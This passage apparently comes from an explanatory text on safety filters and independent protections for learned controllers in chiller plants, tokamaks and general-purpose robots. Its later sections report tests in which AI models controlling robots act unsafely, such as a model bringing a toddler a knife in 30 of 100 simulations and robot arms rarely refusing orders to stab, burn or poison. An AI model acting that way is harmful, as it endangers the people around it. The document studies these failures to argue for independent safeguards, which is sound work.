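Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars or walls, and circling quickly inside a walled square. One of their filters simulated each proposed command followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy. It passed the command only if the car could come almost to a stop without hitting anything. Over five training runs per task, this filter allowed no violations, and the agents' final scores matched or exceeded those of agents trained without it. On the circling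 task, the agents also learned faster, probably because the filter kept them from spending time on crashes. Agents can score higher with the filter even though $L$ cannot be negative, because $L$ compares the best possible policies, which training may not find.

Real plants can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- The filter has to be perfect. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method of calculating it does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, whereas the agent in the trials with Trane used 50 measurements.
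- The plant and the reward have to stay the same. Scale builds up in chillers, technicians recalibrate sensors and electricity prices change.
- Training has to start from a safe state. Staff may switch an agent on after a fault, when the plant is already too close to a limit.
- The result holds only in the long run. The two car tasks had training budgets of 100,000 and 150,000 steps. At one step every five minutes, that would be about 11 and 17 months of plant operation.

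The car also had an unusually convenient backup, because a stationary car in an empty arena is safe. Stopping the chillers in a clinic is hazardous, so a filter there would need a backup that keeps the building cool.

Uncertainty makes a real filter less permissive. For the invented chiller, the minimum setpoint of $8 - x$ allowed for disturbances of 1 °C a minute. If the designers are less sure and allow for 2 °C, the minimum becomes $10 - x$. With the water at 3 °C, the agent's range then shrinks by a third, from 5–11 °C to 7–11 °C. Better measurements of the disturbances can therefore improve performance without any change to the agent.

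In *HMARL-CBF*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2025) also used layered learning to train a group of simulated vehicles to cross conflicting roads. An upper policy chose manoeuvres to help the vehicles cooperate, and lower policies carried them out within limits set by control barrier functions. The vehicles were safer and performed better than those trained with earlier methods. Ahmad and colleagues describe safety as guaranteed but report a combined success and safety rate of at least 95%. The remaining cases could be collisions or just vehicles that failed to arrive, and anyone relying on the guarantee would need to know which.

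### Moving an agent to another site

A supervisory interface makes some kinds of transfer easier. Two chillers may need very different compressor speeds to produce water at 7 °C, but their own control loops set those speeds, so an agent that sends temperature setpoints does not have to learn them. The CIRCLES team used the same advantage when it designed its agent to work with as many types of car as possible.

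The safety argument is harder to move. For the invented chiller, the coldest the water can get is

$$x_{\min} = r_{\min} - \frac{\bar{w}}{g},$$

where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest permitted setpoint, $\bar{w}$ the largest disturbance and $g$ the loop's gain. At the original site, this is 5 − 1/0.5 = 3 °C. Suppose a second site has a slower loop, with a gain of 0.25, and disturbances of up to 1.5 °C a minute. With the same setpoint limit, its water can fall to −1 °C.

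The second site needs a minimum setpoint of 9 °C to restore the margin. If the agent's requests at the first site were spread evenly between 5 and 11 °C, the new limit would raise two thirds of them to 9 °C. The plant would be safe, but it would mostly run at that one setpoint instead of the ones the agent requested. Engineers could detect this by running the copied agent at the new site without applying its commands and counting how many the local limits would change.

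The hazard table also needs new entries. A second building may have a clinic where the first had offices, or its freeze cut-out may share a sensor with the control loop. Some preparation carries over, such as the checklist of data faults from the first Trane site.

Simulated tests of transfer tend to change only part of the problem. Vallon and Borrelli's model car did well on unfamiliar tracks, but the car and its brakes were unchanged. Malik's policies also coped with a larger electricity grid, but the test was too easy to reveal differences between them. Engineers can learn little from either result about moving an agent to a plant with different equipment.

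In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written instructions. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the version that runs on the robot itself can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when the new robot has a very different shape and sensors.

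Adapting to a new robot from 200 examples is fast for learning tasks, but 200 examples are far too few to support a safety claim. Even if they were all independent tests and the robot passed every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, with 95% confidence. The new robot also has its own stopping distance, reach and maximum force, so its safety controller needs new limits however quickly the model adapts.

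According to the commentary *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, dropped the term "collaborative robot" and treats safe collaboration as a property of the application, including the task and the workplace, rather than of the machine. For example, the same robot arm might be allowed to work beside people when packing towels but need a fence when packing knives.

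### Two fusion experiments

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. In experiments on two tokamaks, learning agents had very different amounts of authority.

In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced the magnetic control loops of TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, with a single learned policy. The conventional design uses separate loops for the plasma's position and current, with another loop around them for its shape. The policy handled all of these, reading 92 measurements and setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. The team produced a wide variety of plasma shapes, and held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once, by changing the reward instead of designing a new set of loops for each shape.

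A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed control to the policy. The team built operating limits into the training, so staying within them depended on what the policy had learned. The machine's hardware protections could still act, but no regulating loop remained to correct a poor voltage command.

Removing the loops also made control less accurate. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by DeepMind and the TCV team, lists control accuracy, steady-state error and training time as drawbacks of reinforcement learning compared with conventional feedback. The learned policy was worse than the old loops at removing steady-state error, the lasting offset that a PID controller's integral term eliminates. The team changed the agent's design and training to reduce all three problems, and tests on TCV confirmed the improvements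 seen in simulation.

In 2024, Seo and colleagues used an agent to supervise the existing control system on the DIII-D tokamak and avoid tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic field that confines the plasma and can end the experiment abruptly. The agent chose targets for the total heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape. The control system then worked out the coil currents and the power of each heating beam, while keeping other quantities within limits set by the operators.

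The agent trained on a model that had learned from past experiments to predict the likelihood $T$ of an instability. Its reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k, \\ k - T & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta_N$ is a normalised measure of plasma pressure and $k$ is a threshold that the researchers chose. The agent therefore raised the pressure as long as the predicted risk was acceptable. In experiments, it kept that risk below the threshold under conditions that were difficult for preprogrammed control.

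The DIII-D agent left more of the old control loops in place, but those loops did not prevent tearing instabilities. If the agent had failed, they would have kept holding its last targets, even if those targets were leading to an instability. Protection against tearing depended on a learned prediction, much as the temperature limits on the simulated gas platform depended on the agent's reward.

The experiments had different goals, so they cannot show which arrangement performs better. Direct control was useful at TCV because the researchers wanted plasma shapes that would otherwise have needed new control loops. At DIII-D, the existing loops could already produce the plasma that the agent's task required, and the difficult part was choosing the targets.

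Researchers have since continued to work on direct control. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that learned controllers reached their targets on DIII-D from the first experiment, without further tuning and without the usual step of reconstructing the plasma's magnetic equilibrium from measurements. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites similar work for the EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U tokamaks. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes a related neural network that shaped plasmas precisely on TCV, but leaves its use in routine operation to future work.

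### General-purpose robots above safety controllers

A safety controller built for a factory robot that welds the same joint all day needs to cover only a few hazards. It has no rules for the boiling water, knives and medicine that a general-purpose robot in a kitchen might handle in one morning.

Gemini Robotics 2 has two main layers. The upper one, Gemini Robotics ER 2, understands the scene and plans tasks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that this layer can call lower-level controllers as tools. One such tool is a second learned model that turns images and instructions into movement. The layer directly below the planner is therefore often another neural network, and any independent protection has to come from the robot's own safety controllers.

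*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier version, describes combining reasoning about safety with low-level systems, such as collision avoidance, that the model triggers when needed. A collision-avoidance system can protect people when the model is wrong only if it activates based on its own sensor readings, without needing the model to trigger it.

The table compares hazards that a fixed safety controller can handle with hazards that require an understanding of the task. Two examples, peanuts and the upright glass, come from *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), which introduced a set of tests called ASIMOV.

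| Hazard | What a fixed safety controller can do | What requires understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits a person | Slow or stop the arm when a scanner detects someone, and limit its force | Predicting that a child is about to run past |
| A joint moves too fast or too far | Enforce speed and position limits | Nothing more |
| A humanoid falls on someone | Keep the robot balanced or lower it gently | Noticing that the floor ahead is wet |
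| Wine spills from a glass | Limit the tilt of the gripper | Knowing that the gripper holds a full glass |
| The robot hands a toddler a knife | Very little, because a slow and gentle movement breaks no limit | Recognising the knife and the toddler |
| The robot serves peanuts to someone with an allergy | Nothing | Knowing about the allergy |

Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm safe, but a walking robot that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. Designers now have to consider this case because Gemini Robotics 2 controls a humanoid's whole body, whereas earlier Gemini models controlled only the upper body.

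Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect people nearby and stop a humanoid until they leave. This is a useful extra layer of protection, but it cannot replace a certified scanner. On a test of finding key moments in video, its average timing error was 0.96 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover about 1.5 metres. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the similar feature in version 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work.

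Google DeepMind released a newer version on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable model for controlling robots, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. Better models should make fewer mistakes with knives and peanuts, which no fixed controller can prevent, but they do not change the reasons for having an independent scanner and force limits.

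Tests of other models suggest that this understanding still has far to improve. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on a second version of ASIMOV, which includes limits specific to a robot's body, such as how much it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, every model broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider such limits, physics and images together. SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, allows at most one failure in ten demands. The tested models are now more than a year old, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 does better than its predecessor on safety tests, but newer models from other companies still make serious mistakes.

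*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation and answered in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situation. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed these situations to expose failures, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in a home. The results do show that passing a written test is weak evidence of safe behaviour in a robot.

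Refusals are not a dependable protection either. In September 2026, Robocurve gave three models control of real robot arms and asked them to perform five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, with 20 for each combination of model and task, that model refused this task every time, and the other 14 combinations produced two refusals in 280 trials.

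### The case for end-to-end learning

An end-to-end system learns the whole path from sensors to motors. Its supporters can point out that every fixed interface discards information and rules out some useful behaviour. The CIRCLES agent did not know the distance to the car ahead, and TCV's separate loops made new plasma shapes laborious to produce. General models are also improving quickly. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite recent work in which OpenAI's Astra, a model not built specifically for robots, beat specialised robot models at handling objects.

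Supporters can also argue that safety should be part of what the model learns, because a fixed controller cannot recognise a toddler or a peanut. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a training method that estimates from which states the robot can still stay safe, and puts safety ahead of the task only where necessary. In five navigation and manipulation tests, this method balanced safety and performance better than other training methods.

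These are good arguments for learning more of the task and for teaching models about hazards, but much weaker arguments for removing independent protections. A robot can learn every movement end to end while a separate scanner still stops it when someone comes too close. The scanner slows the robot somewhat near people, but most of that slowdown is needed to avoid hitting them.

Broader ability does not automatically make a robot safer. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports a tension between generalisation and safety in tests of eight robot models. Ordinary measures of success can also miss unsafe behaviour, because a robot may complete its task but hurt someone while doing it. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) adds safety scores to existing robot tests, but those tests lack the signals needed to score closeness to people, heat damage and spills.

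Some hazards can be recognised only by understanding the situation, and developers often have no independent protection against them to keep. They can still reduce the number of situations in which the model is the only safeguard. A robot that never brought a toddler a knife in 100 simulations could still do so in up to 3% of similar cases, whereas a locked knife drawer works regardless of the model's output. The lock also makes the robot less general, because it can no longer chop vegetables. Its owner has to decide whether that help in the kitchen is worth the risk.
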